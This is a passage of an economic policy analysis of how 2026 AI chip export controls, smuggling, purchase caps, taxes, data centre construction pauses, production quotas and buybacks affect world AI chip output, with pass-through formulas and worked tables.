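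The rule covers only exports from the United States. The law firm Covington explains in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments of the same chips to China from anywhere else. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must first go to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% tariff.

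The rule also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States, measured in computing power. IFP estimates that this allows exports of about 787,500 H200s. The estimate starts from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and assumes that about half were H200s and that 75% of those went to US data centres. On the same assumptions, AMD could export roughly 29,600 MI325Xs. Because the sales data are uncertain, IFP puts the highest plausible total at about a million chips.

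This limit has little to do with how scarce chips are. It is based on US shipments since the product's launch, so exports can be allowed during a shortage in 2026 because of chips Americans bought in 2024. It also hardly grows, because few Americans still buy new H200s. Nvidia sold 23,000 Hopper chips worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all of them were H200s and three quarters went to the United States, they would have raised the limit by only about 8,600.

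Scarcity enters through two statements that an applicant has to certify and support with data:

- The United States has enough of the product that the exports won't delay any existing or new US order for the applicant's advanced chips.
- The exports won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.

IFP notes that both statements cover phone processors, gaming GPUs and server processors as well as accelerators, because the legal definition depends on how a chip is made, not what it is for. But the statements protect only use in the United States, so a US company that wants chips for a data centre in Norway may get no protection.

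Read literally, the foundry condition would block nearly all new H200 production for China while TSMC's lines are full, and almost none in a slump. It therefore fits the economics better than a fixed volume limit. But Nvidia can't see what TSMC would do with the capacity if Nvidia gave it up, and the rule provides no method for determining this.

### IFP's test and its calculation

IFP proposes a method for judging whether a chip export to China diverts supply from US customers. For chips that already exist, IFP asks whether at least one US customer would have bought them at the price offered to Chinese buyers. For new production, IFP counts the export as diverting supply if the Chinese order shares an input with chips for US customers, that input is scarce, and the input would otherwise have gone into those US chips.

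IFP finds only weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing H200s to China would divert supply, because few customers were buying them. Private pricing makes the question harder to settle. The $27,000 price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers was below US online prices, but some large customers could apparently get H200s for $17,000 to $19,000. IFP therefore wants BIS to ask applicants for their order books and prices.

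The test for existing stock is strict and does not measure scale. Suppose US customers would have bought 50,000 of Nvidia's 700,000 stored H200s at $27,000. Exporting the whole stock would fail the test, even though 93% of the chips would otherwise have stayed in the warehouse.

For new production, IFP judges it highly likely that all three conditions held in 2026. It then estimates the cost to US customers from the memory that each chip needs:

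1. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3e and a B200 uses eight of the same type.
2. Each new H200 therefore takes the memory of 6/8, or 0.75, of a B200.
3. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 0.75 of one performs 3,375 trillion.
4. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion.
5. US customers lose 3,375/1,979, or about 1.7 times the computing power that China gains.

IFP says this is a maximum because it assumes that HBM supply is fixed. If memory makers respond to the Chinese order by producing more, the loss shrinks in proportion. If new output replaces half of the displaced memory, each H200 displaces 0.375 of a B200, and the loss is about 0.85 times China's gain.

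| Share of displaced memory that new output replaces | B200s displaced per H200 | US loss for each unit China gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (IFP's assumption) | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.4 |

The share in the left-hand column is the pass-through for an added purchase. The two sides break even at 41%. The one-year estimates in the previous section are far below that, so IFP's assumption is reasonable for 2026, but it would be a poor one for exports that continued into the 2030s.

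Two other assumptions raise the result. IFP counts every lost B200 as a US loss, but by its own estimate only about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If US customers would have received 75% of the B200s, their loss falls from 1.7 to about 1.3 times China's gain. IFP also assumes that memory is the scarce input. A B200 contains two large processor dies and an H200 contains one. If wafers were scarce instead, each H200 would displace about half a B200, and the loss would be 1.1 times the gain.

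The result would change in the opposite direction if H200 production displaced other chips. IFP estimates that the loss would be nearly twice China's gain if the displaced chip were AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and close to 2.6 times if it were Microsoft's Maia 200.

In 2025, when Congress was considering a law to give US customers priority, Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world. The public evidence is mostly consistent with that claim for H200s that were already in a warehouse, but the claim is hard to believe for new chips in 2026, because Nvidia shifted H200 capacity to American orders when Chinese sales stalled.

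### What reached China

Companies asked to export 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures in November. IFP estimated that the volume limit would allow at most 817,000 to a million chips, so BIS had approved close to the maximum within months.

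The 3.4 million figure equals about a sixth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but it is an unreliable measure of Chinese demand. Applicants who expect to get only part of what they request have a reason to ask for more, as TSMC's customers do.

Using every approval might also have conflicted with the foundry condition. If AMD stayed within its own limit, Nvidia's share was at least about 850,000 H200s. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock at the end of 2025, so it would have needed at least 150,000 more, made during the shortage. Those chips would probably have counted as diverted under IFP's test.

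Very few of the approved chips arrived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by May. In July, a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, though the $2.4 billion also includes other Hopper products. In November, Colette Kress said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason.

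By then the main obstacle was China's government, which restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on US technology. In early November, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the reported price, so most of them can't be part of the $2.4 billion in sales.

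These chips probably include much of the stock whose whereabouts were unclear after March. They amount to about 3% of the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and nobody is using them. If they include the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026, the memory in those chips could have gone into about 190,000 B200s. In that case, US customers lost computing power that China did not gain.

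### Barred buyers who rent or smuggle

A sales ban removes fewer purchases than it seems to if the barred buyers can get the same chips another way, as Chinese companies could by renting them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), as US controls tightened, demand for the most advanced chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres sold computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

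Suppose a ban stops 100,000 direct chip purchases, but overseas data centres buy 60,000 more chips to serve the same customers. Total demand then falls by only 40,000 chips. At a pass-through of 75%, world output falls by 30,000 chips rather than 75,000.

In November 2026 BIS acted against this kind of renting. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS calculates total processing performance by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so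 the threshold is roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s, far fewer than a large AI model needs.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for users whose headquarters are in the United States, so an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia.

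There is an unusually direct forecast of pass-through for this rule. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress said it would cost nothing, because Nvidia had a backlog of orders for chips such as Vera Rubin. If she is right, other buyers will take every chip the barred customers would have used, and pass-through will be zero.

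Kress has an interest in reassuring investors, but her claim fits the other evidence that customers are queuing for chips. It fits less well with Nvidia's assurance that foreign sales never deprive Americans of chips. If US customers are ready to take the chips that Chinese-backed data centres can no longer get, then sales to those data centres were delaying US orders.

Smuggling weakens a ban in a similar way. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is less than a fifth of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in its best quarter that year. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggling, so estimates rely on press reports, customs data and resale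 listings.

A more recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell these chips to China. Such patterns can indicate the type of chip but not where it was used, so a model trained on rented Blackwells in Malaysia would presumably carry the same traces as one trained on smuggled chips in Shenzhen.

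Smuggled chips affect world output the same way ordinary sales do. TSMC makes the chip, a company in a third country buys it, and Nvidia may record the revenue in good faith. Better enforcement therefore has the same effect on output as a wider ban. In November the Commerce Department put restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. During a shortage, the chips Megaspeed would have bought should go to other buyers.

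### GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required designers to offer advanced AI chips to US companies before selling them to China. It would also have prevented designers from offering Chinese customers lower prices than American ones. Nvidia, with support from the White House, persuaded Congress to leave the act out of that year's defence bill.

A right of first refusal restricts exports more when chips are scarce. In a shortage, US companies would claim nearly every chip, and the law would work like a ban. In a slump, they would decline the chips, and exports would keep factories busier. The law would have had the same effect as the supply conditions in the January rule, except that BIS could see from customers' purchases whether they wanted the chips and would not have to guess.

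The AI OVERWATCH Act is closer to a plain ban. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the revised version as a permanent ban. Both say it would also restrict remote access. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

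A ban's effect on output depends on whether it lasts 18 months or is permanent. Over 18 months, buyers already in the queue would probably make up for any lost demand, so TSMC would have no reason to change its plans. A permanent ban could lower TSMC's estimate of demand for 2029 and later. Even then the change should be small, because Chinese companies can't legally buy Blackwells now and President Trump has repeatedly said that they shouldn't. The law would remove only the possibility of a later government reopening the market.

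Nvidia has changed its position. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to US companies. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored GAIN AI, replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill that would do this.

### Does lost revenue weaken US chip research?

Opponents of export controls argue that the controls harm US technology in the long run. In the opinion piece *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Tiahrt (2026) argues that they deprive US chip companies of money for research and help the Chinese company Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, defended the January rule on related grounds, saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

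Research on other industries and earlier controls gives this argument some support. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) cites Crosignani and colleagues, who found that US suppliers lost profits, market value and jobs after controls cut them off from Chinese customers. Another study it cites found that US suppliers of restricted products innovated less after the restrictions took effect.

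But a supplier loses revenue only if it can't sell to anyone else. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China was about 2% of its revenue in that quarter, and Kress expects the new rule to cost nothing. Even if Nvidia lost the full $62 billion in Jefferies' upper estimate and nobody else bought the chips, it would keep about 87% of its revenue at the current annual rate. At its expected gross margin of 72%, that would leave roughly $290 billion a year before research and other operating expenses, so Nvidia could probably still fund all its research projects.

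The argument would be stronger in a slump or for a company with lower margins. It is also stronger for ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Every advanced chipmaker depends on ASML's machines, so a cut in its research could eventually slow TSMC as well as its Chinese competitors.

### Whether a ban speeds up Huawei and SMIC

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes them. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, more of them want Huawei's. How much this raises Huawei's output depends on how elastic chip supply is within China.

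Suppose a ban deprives Chinese buyers of 500,000 accelerators and Huawei's chips are as good as the banned ones. If the supply elasticity in China is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is 1, Chinese production rises by about 45,000, leaving Chinese buyers with 455,000 fewer chips. At a supply elasticity of 1, production would rise by 250,000.

The low figure seems closer to the truth for now. IFP says Huawei produces far fewer chips than Chinese companies want. If Huawei already has a queue of buyers, losing Nvidia as a competitor lengthens it but doesn't give SMIC more machines. The United States also restricts HBM, so extra dies from SMIC would not help if Huawei ran out of memory first.

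Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. IFP calculated in March that a million H200s would provide about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026, which puts domestic production at the equivalent of about 250,000 H200s. Tiahrt reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of the year. At that rate, both figures can be right only if the average Huawei chip has about a fifth of an H200's computing power. Otherwise, Huawei has produced more than IFP expected, or the count includes chips made from stockpiled parts.

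The ban could have a larger effect over several years, because assured demand encourages investment. Bonnet and colleagues cite a study that found Chinese companies that relied on US imports innovated more after the controls. They themselves find that, if anything, Chinese production capacity grew, though they think long-planned government support probably explains it.

Beijing's import restrictions make the US ban matter less. As long as China's government keeps H200s out, Huawei can count on its home market whatever Washington decides. Beijing has already turned down most of the chips Washington approved, so there is little reason to think that permitting exports in 2027 would persuade it to stop replacing US chips. Supporters of exports can argue that Beijing would have been less determined to replace them if Washington had not restricted them in the first place, and that may well have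 been true in 2019 or 2022.

### Controls on equipment

Restrictions on chipmaking machines work on supply, so the elasticities have the opposite effect. Suppose a lack of machines prevents Chinese factories from making 100,000 chips. The price in China rises, other producers there make a little more, and some buyers drop out. By the same steps as for a loss of demand, where R is now the lost production:

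Fall in output = R × d / (s + d)

With a supply elasticity of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 1, a ban on chip sales that removes 100,000 purchases reduces output by 9,000 chips, while a ban on chipmaking equipment that removes 100,000 chips of supply reduces it by 91,000. When supply is this inelastic, banning chip sales does little to reduce production, but banning equipment is very effective.

An equipment ban takes longer to work, because SMIC keeps the machines it has. It also works only if no other country sells the missing machines. Bonnet and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with monthly trade data for 32 categories of chips, equipment and materials from January 2017 to August 2024. They compared exports of US-controlled products with exports of unaffected products and exports to unaffected destinations, before and after new restrictions in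 2020, 2022 and 2023.

US chip exports to China fell by 21%, while US equipment exports showed no clear change. Equipment exports to China from the other chipmaking economies rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year, with increases of 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. The overall rise took around eight months to appear and then persisted. Chip exports from these economies also rose at first but later fell, and Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment declined.

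This is good evidence that equipment buyers found other suppliers, but weaker evidence about AI chips. The trade categories are broad and include machines for making the older chips used in cars and appliances, which the controls mostly didn't restrict. Chinese factories may also have bought machines early because they expected Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their own rules, as both did in 2023. And the study covers only trade with China, so it can't show whether the chips the United States stopped exporting went to other buyers or were never made.

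The proposed MATCH Act, which is in the same defence bill as AI OVERWATCH, addresses the gap between countries' export controls. According to Eastland, it would have US officials negotiate with allies first, then apply controls to foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned those companies from maintaining restricted machines already in China, but the current one would require them to get US permission. Refusing permission could reduce Chinese chip output sooner than a ban on new machines, because factories need regular maintenance.

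Equipment makers can also sell to other buyers. TSMC said in October that machines were in short supply, so a machine that SMIC can't buy may go to a factory in Taiwan or Arizona, if TSMC needs that type. China would then lose capacity and the rest of the world would gain some, just as a ban on chip sales gives other buyers more chips during a shortage.

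## What pass-through implies for purchase limits, caps, taxes and construction limits

Governments can limit how many AI chips their own companies buy, and companies can limit their own purchases. Buyers not covered by a limit can then buy some of the chips that covered buyers give up. Pass-through is higher when the limit covers most of the market, because few other buyers are left to take those chips.

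Suppose a cap covers a fraction c of world purchases (its coverage) and is binding, which means that the covered buyers would buy more if they could. When the price falls, only the rest of the market, 1 − c, can respond by buying extra chips. Step 2 of the original derivation becomes d × x × (1 − c) × Q, and the result is:

Pass-through = s / (s + (1 − c) × d)

With a demand elasticity of 1, this gives:

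| Coverage | Supply elasticity 0.1 | Supply elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | 57% |
| 75% | 29% | 80% |
| 95% | 67% | 95% |

When supply is inelastic, a cap's effect depends heavily on the last few buyers outside it. If they make up 5% of the market, they would have to triple their purchases to absorb a tenth of world output. The formula is least reliable in this case because it implies that the price would fall by two thirds, which is far too large a change to treat the supply and demand curves as straight lines. It works better for a 1% cut, which would lower the price by about 7%.

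The 75% row corresponds roughly to the United States, since IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is there. But that estimate covers installed chips, while the formula uses the share of current purchases. The two could differ because American companies also buy chips for data centres abroad, and other countries may be buying faster than they used to. At a supply elasticity of 0.1, pass-through would be 20% if the US share of purchases were 60%, and 40% if it were 85%.

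A national cap's coverage would also depend on its wording. If the cap applied to chips installed in the United States, Microsoft could install the same chips in Norway instead. A cap on American companies wherever they build would cover those chips, but not chips that foreign companies install in the United States.

### One company buying less

Suppose a cloud company that buys 10% of the world's accelerators halves its purchases. The company's 10% share barely affects the formula's result, which is a pass-through of 10% at a supply elasticity of 0.1. In a shortage like that of 2026, other customers in the queue would take every chip the company gave up. Restraint by a single buyer would therefore do little to reduce the world total, at least for the first year or two.

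They don't account for the change in who holds the chips. The company's share of new accelerators drops from 10% to 5%, and other buyers get the difference. Whether that helps depends on what those buyers do. If the company was training unusually dangerous models and a bank now uses the chips to detect fraud, the restraint has helped without reducing production. If a less careful competitor gets them, the restraint may have made matters worse.

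A lasting commitment can also affect production. The next table uses the supply elasticities from the seven-year estimate (0.05, 0.67 and 3) and a demand elasticity of 1. In each row, the covered buyers together buy 100,000 fewer chips a year for seven years.

| Who cuts purchases | Coverage | Years 1–2 | Years 3–4 | Years 5–7 | Chips never made, out of 700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 10% | 5% | 43% | 77% | 326,000 |
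| One country | 75% | 17% | 73% | 92% | 456,000 |
| Nearly every country | 95% | 50% | 93% | 98% | 581,000 |

Even a single company that gives up chips prevents almost half of them from being made, provided that suppliers believe the commitment. A press release probably won't persuade TSMC, because the buyer could later reverse its decision. Giving up reserved capacity and cancelling data centre sites would be more convincing, especially as TSMC already checks what its customers are building.

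The opposite claim, that every chip not bought is a chip not made, is just as wrong for 2026. It is nearly true when factories are idle and sellers hold their prices, or when a cap covers the whole world. For one company acting alone, pass-through stays below 80% even in years 5–7.

It can be hard to tell whether another buyer has replaced a lost purchase. In November 2026, after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, sellers were looking for new buyers for thousands of Nvidia B300 chips. Chen points out in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Deliveries to Four Southeast Asian Countries* that a cloud company that had been short of GPUs could take them and keep its existing orders. But another company might take them instead of chips it had planned to order for the next quarter, in which case Nvidia would lose orders even though every B300 had found a buyer.

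### Training pauses

AI companies can also stop using chips for a particular purpose without buying fewer of them. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training runs because of cybersecurity concerns, according to *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026). A pause like this frees chips already in data centres for serving customers or running other experiments.

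The chips had plenty of other uses in 2026. CNAS reports that Anthropic had tightened its peak-hour limits on customers' use of its Claude models, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said his company was short of computing capacity.

Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 accelerators, uses 30,000 of them for training, and stops training for two weeks. The pause frees as much computing time as 1,150 accelerators provide in a year. A cloud company that plans its purchases years ahead has little reason to change those plans in response.

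On the available evidence, OpenAI's pause changed how it used existing chips but had no visible effect on chip orders. Nvidia's data centre revenue and its commitments to suppliers both rose sharply in the quarter to October. However, the revenue is weak evidence about new orders, because most of the chips sold that quarter had been ordered before August, and the growth in commitments could hide a small change.

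A pause that developers expected to last for years could have a different effect, because they would need fewer chips unless their customers' use of existing models grew enough to make up for the lost demand. Cloud companies would take that into account before building more data centres.

### National caps

During a shortage, a cap on chip purchases doesn't bind if it is higher than the number of chips suppliers can deliver. If American companies want 150 chips and suppliers can deliver only 100, a cap of 120 doesn't reduce purchases for now. It will start to bind when new factories can supply more than 120. Because TSMC can anticipate this, the cap could reduce investment before it limits purchases.

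If the cap binds, its effect depends on how much unmet demand there is among buyers it doesn't cover. Suppose world demand is 150, capacity is 100, and every buyer gets two thirds of what it wants. A cap then removes 10 purchases.

| Coverage | Chips that uncovered buyers get | Chips they want | Extra chips they take | Fall in output at an unchanged price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 112.5 | 10 | none |
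| 75% | 25 | 37.5 | 10 | none |
| 95% | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The world's queue is 50 chips long in every row, but when coverage is high, most of it is capped buyers, who can't take the extra chips. A US cap that removed a tenth of world purchases in 2026 would therefore probably have left production unchanged, while an international cap of the same size might have reduced it. This assumes that foreign buyers could have installed the extra chips. In the 75% row, they would have to increase their purchases by 40%, which many could not do within a few months.

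Once the queue has gone, a cap creates a gap between the prices for buyers inside and outside the cap. For example, if a US cap removes a tenth of world purchases, with a supply elasticity of 0.1 and an original price of $30,000, the price outside the cap falls to about $21,400, while American companies would pay about $34,000 for one more chip. Anyone who can get a chip past the cap to an American company, or rent it to one from abroad, can share in that $12,600 difference.

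One response is to combine the cap with export controls. In an interview, *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, computing policy researcher Lennart Heim suggests that if US rules drove AI training overseas, the United States could use export controls to keep chips from leaving the country, or send them only to allies that enforce similar rules. The formula counts barred countries as covered because they can't buy extra chips. If they would otherwise account for 10% of world purchases, coverage rises from 75% to 85% and pass-through from 29% to 40%.

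A national cap may also gain less time than its supporters hope. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that company could also buy the chips Americans gave up, it would presumably catch up sooner.

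### An international cap

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training worldwide. They don't think governments are ready to sign it.

The draft's main limit is a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is fewer than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach this limit. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would take under three hours.

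The agreement would remove the need to buy chips for training, but companies could still buy them to run existing models. If training accounts for 40% of the world's chip purchases and nothing replaces it, demand falls by 40%. With initial demand of 150 and capacity of 100, demand would drop to 90, so production would fall even though unmet demand had equaled half of output.

A limit on training differs from a cap with 95% coverage because companies that stop training can still buy chips for other work. When the price falls, they may run existing models more often or on more tasks. The original formula, without the coverage term, is therefore the better guide. It is also the better guide to a proposal that Sastry and colleagues list, to enforce "compute caps" through physical limits on how chips connect to one another. A company could own as many chips as before but could not combine them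 for one very large training run.

The draft also covers the chips themselves. Within 120 days, member countries would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Chip sales between members would normally be approved, and sales to non-members refused. Non-members would therefore find it hard to buy the chips that members no longer wanted, which would raise pass-through even if several countries stayed out.

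### A tax on chips

If a tax and a cap cover the same buyers and leave them with the same number of chips, they have the same effect on world output, at least where sellers take the price as given. The tax also raises revenue. But the government has to guess what tax rate will reduce purchases to the intended level, which is difficult when nobody knows the demand elasticity.

In a shortage, even a large tax may not reduce chip production. Suppose an accelerator sells for $35,000, but buyers would still take every chip the factories can make at $50,000. A $10,000 tax raises the cost to $45,000. Some customers drop out, but the rest buy all the chips, so production doesn't change. The government collects $20 billion a quarter if 2 million chips are sold.

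Without a queue, the effect grows over time as supply becomes more elastic. A worldwide tax of 10% lowers output by about 0.9% at a supply elasticity of 0.1, because sellers absorb nearly all of the tax, and by 7.5% at an elasticity of 3. The formula is the tax rate times d × s / (s + d), where d is the elasticity of demand and s is the elasticity of supply. A US tax with 75% coverage would have three quarters of these effects.

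A flat tax per chip also favours powerful chips. A $5,000 tax would add $5,000 to the cost of an H100's worth of computing power on an H200, but only about $2,200 on a B200. Buyers would move towards fewer, more powerful chips, so total computing power would fall by less than the number of chips. Taxing computing power directly would avoid this.

The closest existing example of a chip tax is the US tariff on H200s bound for China. We can learn little from it about how buyers respond to such a tax, because the two governments' import and export decisions affected those sales much more.

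### Data centre construction and the Texas pause

A company that can't open a data centre has less use for new chips. CNAS notes that companies expecting to run short of power invest less in chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. A limit on construction or grid connections can therefore reduce chip demand even if it doesn't restrict chip purchases.

Texas tried a temporary version on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre project seeking to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and paused approvals until the audit was complete. Requests for new power had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres (Foley & Lardner, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification*, 2026). ERCOT then delayed its first review of these large projects (Walton, *Facing an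 estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026).

The order did not ban construction. Existing data centres were not automatically affected, and projects outside ERCOT's grid followed a different process (Bavto, 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*). On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed its reviews in mid-November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

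The 474 gigawatts of data centre requests are a very misleading measure of how many chips were at stake. If an accelerator needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, they could power more than 200 million accelerators. By contrast, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s.

The queue for power seems to be inflated in the same way as the queue for chips. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project* (Kern, 2026) reports that Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the Texas utility commission, said in June that much of the requested load would never come. A state law now requires developers to prove that they control a site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.

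Kern adds that the projects going ahead tend to have a customer and their own power supply. Chevron, for example, is building an off-grid power plant for Microsoft. The first data centre permit after the pause apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project, as FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* also reports.

The Texas pause probably had almost no effect on chip production in 2026. A project still waiting for grid approval in August was unlikely to need chips before 2027, and its developer could look for a site in another state. Even if some chip orders were cancelled, other buyers were waiting for chips.

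Texas's pause could outlast the ERCOT audit, which ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office in January 2027. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. If more places did the same, developers would have fewer alternatives and chip demand would fall further.

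A nationwide freeze on new power connections could sharply reduce demand for chips. Suppose companies buy 60 chips a year, 20 to replace old ones and 40 to expand. If a freeze stopped expansion, purchases would fall by two thirds, to 20. The fall would be smaller if companies replaced chips sooner, which they would have reason to do because newer chips do more computing with the same power. Companies might also keep expanding by building abroad or by generating their own electricity, as some Texas developers already do.

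A limit on data centre construction would hardly change chip output for several months, because cloud companies would first accumulate chips they couldn't install. But TSMC tracks this construction, so it might, unusually, reduce its plans for new factories before Nvidia reported any loss of orders.

### Production quotas

A government or coalition can limit the number of chips manufacturers make instead of the number customers buy. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the coalition's Executive Council could set a yearly limit on AI chip production that would leave room to replace old chips and add some new ones for approved uses. Production would also have to stop at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

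A quota that covers every factory reduces output by exactly the chosen amount, whatever the elasticities are. If some producers are outside it, they respond to the higher price by making more. With k for the share of world production under the quota, the same reasoning as for a purchase cap gives:

Pass-through = d / (d + (1 − k) × s)

The next table compares a purchase cap covering 75% of buyers with a quota covering 90% of production, at a demand elasticity of 1.

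| Supply elasticity | Purchase cap | Production quota |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 91% |
| 3 | 92% | 77% |

The quota works far better than the purchase cap at first, because factories outside the quota can't expand quickly, while buyers outside the cap can place new orders within weeks. Over many years, the cap works better because it lowers the price, which discourages everyone from building factories, while the quota raises the price and gives uncovered producers a reason to build more. If these producers could grow to several times their original size, the quota would lose even more of its effect than the table shows.

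Chipmakers are unlikely to adopt such a limit voluntarily. A forum post, *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, asks whether the leaders of a few companies could slow AI by cutting production by 95%. A reply objects that any company that abandoned the agreement would gain enormously. The incentive to leave grows as more companies take part, because the price is higher and a company that leaves has more unserved customers to sell to.

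A quota's effect also depends on whether it counts chips or computing power. If it allows a million chips a year and each year's chips are 40% more powerful than the last, the computing power added each year still grows by 40%. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses this by restricting research on more powerful AI chips and better ways of making them. A quota on computing power would limit that growth more directly, though inspectors would have to measure each new design.

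### Buying chips to retire them

Someone who wants fewer chips in use could buy them and destroy them. For new chips, this adds to demand, so factories may make more. If a charity or government buys 100,000 accelerators a year at $35,000 each, it spends $3.5 billion, and the effect depends on the supply elasticity:

| Supply elasticity | Extra chips made | Reduction in chips for other buyers | Cost per chip withheld from others |
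|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 | $35,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 90,900 | $38,500 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | 75,000 | 25,000 | $140,000 |

(The costs leave out the rise in price that the purchases themselves cause.)

During a shortage, buying chips to retire them would reduce the supply available to other buyers by roughly as much as supporters expect. A permanent programme would mostly pay for new factories. Ending it suddenly could make it counterproductive, because those factories would remain and other buyers would get their output at a low price.

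Buying used chips doesn't avoid this problem. A cloud company that sells 50,000 old accelerators for destruction may order 50,000 new ones to replace them. If it knows in advance that a government will pay well for old chips, it also has a reason to buy more new ones today.

The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes buybacks, "perhaps with a big mark-up", for people who hand over chips that the authorities haven't located. It also proposes closing the most advanced chip factories and compensating their owners. With those factories closed, the mark-up could not raise production. Buybacks therefore work much better alongside closures than alone, although the high price would reward anyone who secretly kept a factory running.

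It would cost roughly $500 billion to replace the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 with H100s at their average 2025 price. Used chips are worth less, but this estimate excludes factories, data centres and all chips sold since then.

### Limiting purchases or limiting production

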